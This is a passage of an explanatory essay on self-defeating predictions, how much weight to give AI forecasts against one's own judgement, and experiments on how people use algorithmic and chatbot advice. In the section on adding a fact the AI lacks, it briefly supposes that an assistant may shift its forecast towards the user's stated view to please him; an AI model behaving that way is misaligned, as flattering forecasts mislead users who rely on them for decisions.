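Scriven's argument also requires the person to value being unpredictable more than the difference between his best and worst options, and few students do. A man who wants an accounting qualification won't give it up just to spite an assistant that expects him to succeed. He may defy the assistant only when it predicts that he will quit. If he would finish whichever prediction he heard, the assistant can tell him that he will finish and still be right.

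### Defying a probability

The assistant actually gave a 90% chance that the man would quit, so if he finishes, that is only weak evidence against the prediction. Scriven thought a contrary person could defy probabilities too, by doing something 10% of the time when told he will do it 90% of the time. For a single choice, the man could roll a ten-sided die and quit only if it shows a one. But this method fails when the prediction is 50%, because reversing the odds leaves them at 50%.

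*Fixed points and free will* describes a recipe without that gap. The person picks one action for certain if the forecast is close to even, and chooses at random if it is far from even. For example, the man might decide to finish if the forecast is between 25% and 75%, and otherwise to toss a coin. Then no probability the assistant can announce is correct. However, his reaction has to jump at 25% and 75%, and the post points out that known physics seems to exclude true jumps. If his reaction changed very steeply but without a jump, there would be a fixed point.

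### Who finishes the calculation first?

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven had assumed, without saying so, that the man's computer and the college's could both finish their calculations. To predict the man, the college's computer must work out what his computer will conclude about it, and his must do the same for the college's. The more calculation one does, the more the other needs, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that both could finish.

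If the college finishes in time and the man doesn't, he never learns its forecast and can't deliberately defy it. If the college doesn't finish, it can only guess. Lewis and Richardson accepted that for every predictor there could be a person able to escape it. It doesn't follow that one person could escape every predictor, just as every number has a larger one but there is no largest number.

A company with a data centre could therefore probably forecast a student's choice and keep the forecast secret from him if he had only a laptop. This doesn't help an assistant that has to answer when he asks what he will choose, because he can hear the answer and choose something else without calculating anything.

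### The book of life

In a 1968 paper quoted at length in Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines reading a true account of his own future. He finds an old library book about his life that is correct down to the minute. At 3:03 he turns to the entry for 3:21, which predicts that he will be reading that very sentence. He closes the book to prove it wrong, then reopens it at an earlier passage and becomes lost in memories. At 3:21 he misremembers the predicted time as 3:19 and thinks he has proved the book wrong. He looks for the entry to make sure, and reads it at 3:21, as predicted.

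Goldman concluded that a world in which people's acts are determined and predicted could look very much like ours. His story shows that a person can read a correct prediction, try to defy it and fail. But the failure depends on a lucky series of mistakes, and a reader with an alarm clock would have made the prediction false.

Such lapses are much more likely over a year than over 18 minutes. The man may resolve to finish, miss two classes during a busy month at work and never go back, without ever deciding to quit. For an assistant forecasting who will finish a course, Goldman's absent-minded reader is probably a better model than Scriven's determined opponent.

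### Knowing the answer without being able to say it

The paradox can be written as two equations. Let *P* be the assistant's answer and *A* be what the man does. Because he is contrary,

*A* = the opposite of *P*,

but the answer is correct only if

*P* = *A*.

Suppose a man will finish if the assistant tells him he'll quit, and quit if it tells him he'll finish. Whichever it tells him will be wrong. An observer who never interacts with the man can still predict his choice, because the man can't react to a prediction he doesn't hear. For example, if the observer knows that the assistant says "quit" whenever it can't find an answer that would stay correct, the observer can predict that the man will finish.

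*The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens, 2022) explains that when someone is set on defying predictions, a predictor can have the correct one stored in its memory and be unable to reveal it without making it wrong. Broadview Press' *Free Will* (2011) gives the example of Fred, who reads each prediction about his socks and then puts on a different colour. A psychologist can still predict the colour correctly if she keeps the prediction to herself. More intelligence would help an assistant find the right answer, but it still couldn't tell someone like Fred the answer without making it wrong.

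### Does a correct forecast bind the person it is about?

Suppose a scientist examines the man's brain and correctly predicts, without telling him, that he will quit. Donald MacKay, a British neuroscientist, argued in the 1960s that the man could still be free. According to The Grice Club (2011), a philosophy blog, MacKay held that a prediction binds a person only if he would be correct to believe it and mistaken to disbelieve it. Onlookers would be correct to believe the scientist. But if the man believed her, his belief would change the brain she had based her prediction on.

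She could try to allow for the effect of telling him her prediction. Perhaps if she tells him he will quit and he believes her, he will lose heart and quit, but if he doesn't believe her, he will carry on and finish. He would then be correct whether or not he believed her, so he still wouldn't have to accept the prediction.

The main objection is that a statement can be true even if saying it to someone would make it false. "Nobody has mentioned the surprise party to him" is true until somebody says it to him. Similarly, if the scientist says nothing and the man quits, her prediction was correct all along. MacKay's argument shows that the man couldn't have treated the prediction as settled, not that his choice was open. Some predictions also come true whatever the person believes. For example, a compulsive gambler may place his next bet even after hearing that he will.

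So the man doesn't have to adopt the 90% that the assistant calculated before it spoke to him. But he also can't conclude that his real chance of quitting is lower, because hearing the figure may have discouraged him.

### Can he put a probability on his own choice?

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a long dispute over whether a person can assign a probability to doing something while regarding it as a live option. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn say he can't, a view summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

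Wlodek Rabinowicz sets out two of their arguments in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002). In the first, the problem is that philosophers often define a person's probability by the price he would pay for a bet, much as people read a prediction market's price as a probability. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if the man enrols tonight. He might pay £90 for it because he can make sure he wins by enrolling. That price depends on what he would gain by buying the ticket and enrolling, so it doesn't measure how likely he thought he was to enrol.

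This shows that bets are a poor measure of such a belief, but he may still have one. A jockey's bets on his own race would be misleading for the same reason.

The second argument is that a probability for his own choice would be useless, because he should choose by comparing the options, not by predicting his choice. Rabinowicz concludes that deliberation "need not" exclude self-prediction. Levi defends the original view, that it does, in a reply, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Hájek rejects that view altogether in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* and suggests many uses for these probabilities.

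It is easy to find a use in the man's case. Suppose the course costs £1,200 in advance or £150 a month for 12 months, and students who quit do so after three months on average. If his chance of quitting is 90%, he should expect monthly payments to cost him

0.9 × £450 + 0.1 × £1,800 = £585,

so he should pay monthly. If it is 10%, they would cost £1,665 on average, and he should pay in advance. The two plans cost the same when the chance of quitting is about 44%.

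Levi could accept this example, because the man can choose tonight whether to enrol in the course but not whether he finishes it. Finishing depends on whether he goes to class on dozens of later evenings, when he may be tired or busy, and he can forecast those choices much as he would forecast someone else's. Even if deliberation does exclude prediction, it stops him only from assigning a probability to the choice he is making now.

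In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Katia Vavova argues that Hájek dismisses the other side too quickly, overlooking its most plausible version and a real puzzle that everyone faces. The man's forecast that he will miss classes is a good reason to pay monthly, but it would be a poor excuse for missing a class, because he can still go that evening.

### Resolving to do what you probably won't

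The man might accept the 90% and still resolve to finish. Marušić (2015), in *Evidence and Agency*, asks what he should then believe. Believing he will finish goes against the evidence, but if he believes he probably won't, his resolution seems insincere. Marušić answers that if finishing is important to him, he can rationally believe he will do it despite the evidence.

Part of the case for this is that people decide their own actions as well as observe them. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler use the example of someone considering a marathon that assigns places by lottery. She can only estimate whether she will get a place, but she can decide whether to train. They argue that she needs a way to consider the evidence about training without turning her decision into an estimate of what she will do. In the 3:16 AM interview *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, Marušić credits Jean-Paul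 Sartre with seeing what is wrong with treating oneself as an object of prediction.

This looks like wishful thinking, since wanting to finish isn't evidence that he will. Marušić can reply that the man has power over whether he finishes, unlike someone who believes it will be sunny because he has planned a picnic. But the students who quit had that power too. If 100 students with a 90% chance of quitting all followed Marušić's advice, about 90 would wrongly believe they would finish, and those who had paid £1,200 in advance because of that belief would have wasted money.

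The man could instead promise only to try. According to *Promising to Try* (2015), Marušić thinks this leads to a dilemma. If trying means resisting every temptation to quit, the man is still promising against the evidence, and if it doesn't, he has hardly committed himself. But he can promise something between the two, such as going to every class until Christmas unless he is ill. He may have good evidence that he can keep that promise. He can also sincerely intend to finish without believing that he probably will, as long as he acts on the intention.

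### What to do with the 90%

The man should read the 90% as how often people like him quit when nobody had warned them. The assistant might have found 1,000 earlier students of similar age, job and education, 900 of whom had quit. The figure may be a poor guide to what he will do, given how poorly detailed data predicted individual lives in the Fragile Families Challenge. It also doesn't measure how many such students quit after hearing the figure. The college could find that out by warning some of them, chosen at random.

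It would be more useful for him to ask what his chance would be if he took a particular step, such as joining a study group. The step should be one that other students have taken, and he should be able to tell whether he has taken it. Asking what happens if he tries hard won't help much, because many of the students who quit probably meant to try hard too.

The answer can still mislead him. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 students joined a study group and 60 of them finished, while only 40 of the other 800 did. The assistant could correctly report that 70% of those in a group quit, compared with 95% of the rest. But keen students may be more likely to join, and they might have finished anyway. Suppose that in another year the college had too few places in its groups and assigned them by lottery. If 15% of the winners finished, compared with 10% of the losers, joining would lower his chance of quitting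 from 90% to about 85%, and he would need to look for other steps as well.

He should also ask again later. If 600 of the 900 students who quit did so in the first three months, then 300 of the 400 still attending after that went on to quit. So if he is still going to class after three months, his chance of quitting has fallen from 90% to 75%, even if the assistant has learned nothing else about him.

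## How much weight should an AI forecast get against your own judgement?

Suppose the woman who wants the flat thinks the metro line has a 50% chance of opening on time, and her assistant's forecast is 70%. She could keep her own figure, adopt the assistant's or choose one in between. The best choice depends mainly on what information each of them has and how often they make the same mistakes.

### What it means to defer

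*Deference* means adopting somebody else's probability as one's own. Philosophers write it as

P(*A*, given that the expert's probability for *A* is *x*) = *x*.

If the woman defers to her assistant about metro lines, she adopts its forecast of 70%, and would have adopted 20% if it had forecast that instead. Haim Gaifman used this idea in 1988 to define an expert as someone whose probability a person would adopt merely on learning it, according to *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos, 2020). Roussos notes that the definition doesn't help anyone find an expert.

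Deferring to a forecast is much simpler than updating on it according to standard probability theory. In Roussos's example, a Londoner reads on a weather app that there is a 30% chance of a hurricane on Thursday. Under the standard theory, his new probability should depend on how likely he thought a hurricane was beforehand, and on how likely the app was to report exactly 30% with and without a hurricane on the way. Hardly anybody has opinions about the app's likelihood of reporting a particular number, or about the chance of a hurricane in London. If he knows nothing about hurricanes, there is also little reason for his earlier guess to affect the result.

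If a well-calibrated AI assistant gives an event a 30% chance, somebody who knows nothing else has a reason to adopt that figure. Roussos argues that deferring to an expert can be reasonable even when the expert isn't perfectly calibrated, because a layperson usually doesn't know which way the expert errs and can still expect to do better by deferring than by guessing.

Somebody who knows more than the forecaster shouldn't simply adopt its forecast, even if it is perfectly calibrated. If an assistant gives a 30% chance that a woman's train will be delayed, and she has just learned that the tunnels on her line are flooded, she should think a delay is more likely than that.

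### More information or better judgement?

In 2004 the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished between *database experts*, who deserve deference because they have more information, and *analyst experts*, who deserve it because they are better at working out what the information implies. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) makes a similar distinction using a weather forecaster. She may have all the right data but misjudge it because she is drunk. Or her judgement may be excellent, but she doesn't know that one of her listeners has secretly been seeding the clouds to make it rain. If she gives a 5% chance of rain, that listener should instead adopt the figure she would give if she knew about the seeding.

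Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, her listeners would conclude that she was crazy. Even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve complete deference, because nobody can be certain that an adviser is perfect.

Elga says that two people with the same evidence and equally good judgement should give each other's conclusions as much weight as their own. He imagines two friends who study the same crime statistics and disagree about whether the death penalty deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s. If one of them gave his own conclusions a little extra weight, he could list all their disagreements, assume that his friend had made most of the mistakes, and decide that he was the better judge. Elga considers this absurd, since the list contains no evidence about who was right.

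A user who rejects an AI's forecast whenever he disagrees with it, and counts each disagreement as the AI's error, will come to think the AI is a poor forecaster before any question has resolved.

He can avoid this by rating the AI before he considers the question. Elga's view also covers advisers who are better or worse than the person they advise. Suppose the woman thinks in advance that if she and the assistant disagreed about a metro line, there would be an 80% chance that the assistant was closer to the truth. When they do disagree, she should still give it that 80% chance, however convincing she finds her own reasoning.

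### Experts who doubt themselves

The formula for deference doesn't work for every good expert. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert *modest* if it isn't certain that its own opinions are the ones that deserve deference.

Suppose a man thinks a metro line is equally likely to open on time or late. He knows that the best available AI gives a 90% chance of opening on time to lines that will, and 20% to lines that won't. If the AI says 90%, he can be certain that the line will open on time, because otherwise it would have said 20%. His probability is then 100% rather than the AI's 90%, so by the formula he isn't deferring. He would still be wise to let the AI choose his bets. The AI is modest, in that it wasn't sure its 90% was the expert opinion. If it had been sure, it could have drawn the same conclusion as the man and said 100%.

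The most popular repair is to adopt the opinion the expert would have if it learned it was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too weak. Suppose another AI gives 20% to lines that will open on time and 80% to lines that won't. If it learned that its 20% was the expert opinion, it could infer that the line would open on time, so the man can count as deferring to it under the repaired rule. But if he used its actual forecasts to choose between two even bets, he would lose every time.

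Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather use the expert's probabilities than your own. The first AI passes this test and the second fails. They prove that the test is equivalent to a condition they call *Total Trust*, which requires that if you learn the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least a certain number, your own estimate should be at least that number too. The test is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on any reasonable measure.

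The condition has to cover quantities such as profits as well as probabilities. In one of their examples, a person gives three outcomes probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. A bet wins 29 in the first case, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third, so the person should expect to lose 0.26. The expert might hold any of three opinions, and the bet looks profitable under each. The person passes a weaker test that covers only the expert's probabilities, but would still do better to turn down the bet the expert recommends.

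### Should the forecast replace one's own reasons?

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace a layperson's own reasons. If following the authority brings people closer to the truth than working things out for themselves, mixing in their own reasons pulls them back towards their mistakes. Jennifer Lackey and others think people should treat experts as advisers and weigh their opinions with the rest of the evidence. Someone who set aside all her own reasons could not notice when an authority said something absurd. Rico Hauswald has argued that some AI systems can count as authorities even if they have no beliefs or intentions, so the dispute applies to them too.

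The LessWrong post *Local Trust* gives an example that favours combining a forecast with your own judgement. Alice always puts the chance of rain at 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. Without her forecast, a listener would say 40%. He knows that she is slightly overconfident, so when she says 75%, he believes 70%. Suppose that one in six of her forecasts above 50% is for 100%, and that it always rains after those.

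Somebody offers the listener a bet on each of six days when Alice puts the chance of rain above 50%. The listener wins £28 if it rains and loses £72 if it doesn't, so the bet is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72%.

| How he decides | When he bets | Expected result over six days |
|---|---|---|
| He ignores Alice | Never | £0 |
| He lets Alice decide | Every time | £18 |
| He corrects Alice's forecast | Only when she says 100% | £28 |

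He does better with Alice's judgement than with his own, and better still when he combines them. But this works only because he knows how overconfident she is. A user who lowers an assistant's 75% to 70% just because it feels too high doesn't know how overconfident the assistant is, and may well do worse than if he had just copied the forecast. So Lackey is right about people who have something definite to add, but Zagzebski's advice is safer for everyone else, as long as they still watch for absurd answers.

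### Adding a fact the AI doesn't have

A man asks his assistant whether his company will announce job cuts by Christmas, and it gives a 20% chance. He knows that his manager has quietly cancelled next year's training. Suppose 60% of companies that are about to cut jobs quietly cancel training, and 20% of other companies do too.

Of 100 companies like his, 20 will cut jobs, and 12 of those will have cancelled their training. Of the 80 that won't cut jobs, 16 will also have cancelled training. So 12 of the 28 companies that cancelled training will cut jobs, which is 43%.

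He can do this faster with odds. A 20% chance means odds of 1:4. The cancelled training is three times as likely if job cuts are coming, so he multiplies the first number by three. That gives odds of 3:4, or a 43% chance.

The rule fails if the assistant already used the fact. Suppose the assistant had read about the cancelled training in a newspaper, and would otherwise have given odds of 1:12, or about 8%. Its 20% would already take the cancellation into account, so the man would be counting the same fact twice if he raised the figure to 43%. In *Local and Global Deference*, Gallow calls evidence *admissible* if a person should go on deferring to the expert after learning it, and argues that whatever the expert already knows is normally admissible.

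A fact you know can also overlap with what the assistant knows. Suppose the assistant doesn't know that the company has cancelled its training, but does know that its profits have collapsed. Among companies whose profits have collapsed, perhaps 60% of those about to cut jobs cancel their training, but so do 40% of the others. The cancellation is then only 1.5 times as likely if job cuts are coming, and it raises the chance of cuts to 27%.

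The simplest solution is to tell the assistant about the training and ask again, so that it can allow for any overlap. Elga also recommends using the resulting figure, because it is what the forecaster would say with the extra information. The man should leave out his own opinion about the job cuts, in case the assistant shifts its forecast towards his view to please him. If the fact is confidential, he can use the odds rule himself.

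He should be careful with it, though. If the cancelled training has nothing to do with job cuts, moving from 20% to 43% will worsen his expected Brier score by 0.05, which is three times the lead superforecasters had over the best AI systems in January 2026.

### Averaging two opinions

Often a user has no special fact and has simply formed a different impression from the same evidence. In that case it makes more sense to average the two forecasts, with more weight on the better forecaster. John Bates and Clive Granger published a formula for the best weights in 1969. The AI's weight should be

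*w* = (*h*² − *rah*) / (*a*² + *h*² − 2*rah*),

and the person's weight is 1 − *w*. Here *a* is the typical size of the AI's error and *h* is the typical size of the person's. An error is the distance between a forecast and the event's true chance, and its typical size is the square root of the average squared error. The correlation between the two errors is *r*. The formula assumes that neither forecaster is too high or too low on average.

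Suppose the assistant's typical error is 0.10, or ten percentage points, and the woman's is 0.20. She says 50% and it says 70%.

| Correlation | AI's weight | Her weight | Combined forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 66% | 0.089 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 67.5% | 0.097 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 70% | 0.100 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 75% | 0.094 |

Suppose a person's forecasting errors are typically twice as large as an AI's. Her opinion still deserves a fifth of the weight if their errors are independent, but it adds nothing if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. In general, the less accurate forecaster's opinion becomes useless once the correlation reaches *a*/*h*, the ratio of the AI's typical error to the person's. A person and an AI who have read the same articles could easily have errors that correlated.

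The last row looks strange because the best forecast is further from her opinion than the AI's forecast is. But if both of them read the same gloomy article, and she tends to overreact to such articles more than the AI does, her low figure is a sign that the AI's figure is too low as well. Few users could estimate the correlation well enough to act on this.

Even if their errors are independent, combining her opinion with the AI's reduces the typical error only from 0.100 to 0.089, which improves the expected Brier score by 0.002. If she gave both opinions equal weight, the error would rise to 0.112, so she would do better to copy the AI. Elga's equal weighting applies to equally good forecasters. Someone who isn't sure how well she forecasts will usually lose little accuracy by adopting the forecast of an AI with a much better record.

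Averaging is the wrong method when two forecasters have separate information. Suppose both start at 50%, and each then finds a different piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. The average is 70%, but each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. If the two pieces are independent, together they give odds of 49:9, or 84%. A user should therefore ask why she disagrees with the AI before deciding how to combine the forecasts.

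### Asking several AIs

The woman might ask four more assistants and get about 70% from each. If each has a typical error of 0.10 and their errors are independent, the average of the five has a typical error of 0.045. But if the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of 0.092, so the five are worth about 1.2 independent assistants. Adding more assistants could not bring the typical error below 0.089.

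The figure of 0.8 is invented, but Mantic found that leading models do make similar predictions. Elga notes that when many peers agree, the weight they deserve depends on how independently they reached their conclusions.

Agreement among the assistants should therefore hardly reduce the weight the woman gives her own view. If her errors are independent of theirs, she should give the five assistants a combined weight of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for one. She would give them 0.95 if she mistook them for five independent forecasters.

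When the assistants disagree, the formula for deference can't help, as Roussos points out, because nobody can adopt two different probabilities for the same event. Weighting the assistants equally is a reasonable start if they are about equally good. It works less well if one has specialist knowledge or access to private data, according to Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*.

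They propose a system in which each model bets on its own forecast and the size of the bet becomes its weight. For each question, a model receives

bet × (its score − the other models' score − *c* × bet),

where *c* is a fixed number and higher scores are better. Without the last term, a model that expected to beat the others would bet as much as possible. With it, the best bet is in proportion to the expected lead. If *c* is 1, a model that expects to lead by 0.04 should bet 0.02, one that expects to lead by 0.02 should bet 0.01, and one that expects to do worse than the others should bet nothing. In tests on exam-style questions and on a forecasting benchmark, the method was about as accurate as methods in which a central system learns the weights.

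A user who consults several assistants can apply part of this idea. On the metro question, an assistant with access to the contractor's latest accounts should get more weight than one with a better overall record but without that access.

### A treaty to slow down AI

Scott Alexander asked the two systems that had forecast the future of the common cold how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres were doing. FutureSearch's system estimated 1% and Preseen's 2.2%. He cared more about this question, and as he explains on Astral Codex Ten, his movement had recently put its money and energy into making such a treaty happen. He decided that the question was outside what these systems are good at, but admitted that rejecting their forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his worldview was "a bad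 look".

One of his reasons was that the systems' record comes from simpler, shorter-range questions. This is true, and it is a good reason to trust the 1% less. But it isn't a reason to believe any particular higher figure. Someone who sets the forecast aside has to fall back on what he would have believed without it, and rival powers rarely sign treaties that let each other check their most valuable technology. Suppose Alexander would otherwise have said 10%, and he thinks there is a 50% chance that the systems are worthless on this question. If he takes their forecast as 2%, his estimate should be

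0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%.

He might also have information that the systems lack. To get from 1% to 10%, he would need a fact that was 11 times as likely if the treaty was coming as if it wasn't. His movement's campaign is unlikely to be such a fact, because people campaign for many treaties that never happen. He has also written publicly about the campaign, so the systems' forecasts may already reflect it.

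His other reason was that AI experts, including many safety advocates, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. That record mostly concerns the technology, whereas a treaty depends largely on politics, which Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario mostly got wrong. But if AI progresses faster than the systems expect, it may alarm both governments enough to negotiate. That would be a specific reason to think 1% is too low, and Alexander could test it by asking the systems for a forecast that assumes faster progress.

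"Outside its competence" is a good reason to discount a forecast if the user would have said so before seeing the number, and would say the same about a number he liked. If the systems had put the treaty at 40%, Alexander's movement might well have quoted them. An objection that appears only after an unwelcome forecast is probably an excuse. Some forecasts, like the rain of eggplants, are bizarre enough to discredit the forecaster, but a forecast of 1% for an unprecedented treaty isn't one of them.

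The question's wording also limits what the forecast means. A treaty that relied on human inspectors wouldn't count, so the chance of any agreement to slow down AI must be at least as high as the forecast and may be much higher. Alexander also doesn't mention a deadline, and a 1% chance by 2030 would be very different from a 1% chance by 2100.

### From a probability to a decision

Whether the campaign is worth the money depends on how much it changes the chance of a treaty and how much the treaty would be worth, so Alexander could accept the 1% forecast and still have good reason to support the campaign. If a £10 million campaign raised the chance from 1% to 1.5%, and the treaty was worth £10 billion, the campaign would be worth £50 million. A campaign that didn't change the chance would be worth nothing, even if the forecast was 40%.

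Alexander separates forecasts from choices in this way. He thinks an AI that someone asks how to vote should describe what the country might be like under each candidate, rather than name one, and let the voter decide which they prefer. If someone asks whether to marry their partner, the AI might answer that there is an 85% chance of divorce within five years. One person would call off the wedding, and another might think a few good years were worth the risk.

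Dorst and colleagues' idea of letting an expert decide works the same way. The expert supplies the probabilities, but the gains and losses are those of the person who defers.

Suppose the woman will gain £40,000 from buying the flat if the metro line opens on time, and lose £60,000 if it doesn't. She breaks even on average if the chance of it opening on time is 60%. At 70% she gains £10,000 on average, though she might still refuse if losing £60,000 would ruin her. Another buyer with the same possible gain, who would have to sell at a loss of £120,000 if the line was late, would lose £8,000 on average at 70%.

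The weight matters only when the two forecasts would lead her to different decisions. By her own estimate of 50%, she shouldn't buy the flat, but by the assistant's 70% she should. If she averages the two, she should buy only when she gives the assistant more than half the weight. If she broke even at 40% instead, she should buy whatever weight she gave it.

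## How do people weigh AI forecasts in practice?

People usually move less than halfway towards advice, though they move further if they think it comes from an algorithm. Psychologists measure this with *weight on advice*. A person makes an estimate, sees the advice and makes a second estimate. Then

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Weight on advice measures how far a person moves from her first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between them. It is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. Suppose a woman gives a metro line a 50% chance of opening on time, hears 70% from her assistant, and settles on 56%. She has moved 6 of the 20 points, so her weight on advice is 0.3.

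That would be typical. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people move 30–35% of the way toward advice on average, although somebody advised by one randomly chosen person should generally move about 50%. Moving too little can change a decision. If the assistant's forecast deserves a weight of 0.8, the woman should buy the flat. If she gives it a weight of 0.35, her estimate only reaches 57%, just short of the 60% she needs to break even, and she doesn't buy.

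### Giving up on an algorithm after a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people react when they see an algorithm make mistakes. In the first, 361 people played a business school admissions officer who had to predict how well real former students had done compared with their classmates, using facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

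One group saw the model make 15 predictions and learned the true results. Another group made 15 predictions of their own, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for ten more students. They earned $1 for each counted prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was more accurate than the people in all five experiments. Yet participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had just seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

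Users may give up on a perfectly calibrated assistant if they count it as a mistake whenever an event it called likely doesn't happen. If the assistant correctly gives ten independent events a 70% chance each, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them won't happen.

People seem more forgiving of an imperfect algorithm when they have some control over its forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people will use such an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Small changes do little harm to accuracy. If the algorithm correctly forecasts 70%, a user who changes it to 65% worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0025, while one who goes back to her own estimate of 50% worsens it by 0.04.

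### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Some participants read that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier participants' guesses, and others read that it was the average of those guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took the average.

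Participants gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.45 and the people's advice 0.30. At those weights, someone who first guessed 183 pounds would lower the guess to 174 after advice from the algorithm and to 177 after advice from the people. Logg and colleagues found the same preference when participants forecast the chart positions of songs and whether one person would find another attractive. The researchers they asked to guess the result expected people to prefer human advice.

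Even a weight of 0.45 on the advice was probably too low. The advice was the average of 415 guesses, so it should have counted for far more than any one person's guess. People can prefer an algorithm to other advisers and still rely on it too little.

The two sets of results are mostly consistent, because Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had seen no predictions chose the model more often than the human. The alternative to the algorithm also matters, since the algorithm's advantage shrank when Logg and colleagues made participants choose between its estimate and their own.

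Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports another explanation, that Logg and colleagues studied decisions people made for others, while the aversion studies looked at decisions people made for themselves. This doesn't fit the photograph experiment, because participants made their own estimates and could win a bonus for accuracy.

In a later experiment by Logg and colleagues, national security professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

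### A good assistant and a bad one

Unlike a formula, a chat assistant can explain its forecast and answer questions about it. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial of such help, in which people's forecasts became 24–28% more accurate. In November 2023, 991 people predicted six numbers for the end of the year, such as the rouble's exchange rate and how many migrants would cross the Mediterranean to Europe in December.

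One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another had the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts, so the trial doesn't compare AI help with no AI. The errors below are scaled so they can be compared across questions, and lower is better.

| Assistant | Average error | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
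|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, good instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, bad instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The deliberately bad assistant helped about as much as the good one, and the small difference between them could easily be luck (p = 0.391). The good assistant came out ahead only when Schoenegger and colleagues excluded a question about the Bitcoin network's computing power, a choice they made after seeing the data. Yet the bad assistant's own forecasts were much worse. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one.

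The bad assistant may have helped its users because participants could type in any number, and some of their guesses were wildly wrong. This is a simpler explanation than users ignoring its worst advice, though they may have done that too. Few people know how many commercial flights operate around the world in a day, for example. The bad assistant's forecast was 46% too high, yet its users had the smallest errors of the three groups on that question. A forecast that far off can still help somebody who would otherwise be wrong by a factor of ten. This kind of help matters less when the answer is a probability, because nobody can be wrong by more than 100 percentage points.

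The trial used an old model without internet access. Today's systems would probably give better advice, but they are also accurate enough that the person may no longer add anything.

### Does a person improve on the AI?

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study with 77 students and other adults in Berkeley. They worked in teams of three on questions from Polymarket, but each person entered a separate forecast. Some teams could use one of four language models. Ming later sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they had used it.

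| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI had an average score of about 0.136, hardly better than people without it and much worse than the AI alone. Those who used it to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. According to Ming, they mainly used the AI to confirm what they already thought.

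According to the paper's opening summary, people who deferred to the AI were as accurate as it was, but in the paper's results their error was nearly twice the AI's. Someone who copied every answer should have done about as well as the AI, so these people probably changed some of its answers or got worse ones because they asked differently.

The nine people who reasoned with the AI are the best evidence, though weak, that a person can improve on the AI's forecasts. Their lead over the average model could be luck (p = 0.06). Because teammates worked together, the nine results aren't independent. These people also chose how to use the AI, and may have been better forecasters to begin with. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a larger trial.

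Averaging a person's forecast with an AI's, without any conversation between them, has also given disappointing results. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde compared human and AI predictions of how well new ventures would do. Combining the best human expert's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was no more accurate than using Gemini's alone, and they found no gain from any other human-model pairing.

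People and models probably make too many of the same mistakes for a combined forecast to beat both of them. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) works out how weakly their errors must be correlated for that to happen. Current models didn't meet this condition on several forecasting benchmarks, and instructions designed to make their errors differ from people's had little effect.

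Combining AI and human forecasts sometimes helps. Alur and colleagues found their AIA Forecaster slightly less accurate than market prices on 1,610 prediction-market questions, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. A market price already pools many people's opinions, so this result doesn't show that one person's judgment would add as much to an AI forecast.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI. Ming's pilot doesn't test that claim, because its volunteers weren't superforecasters. But Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the claim.

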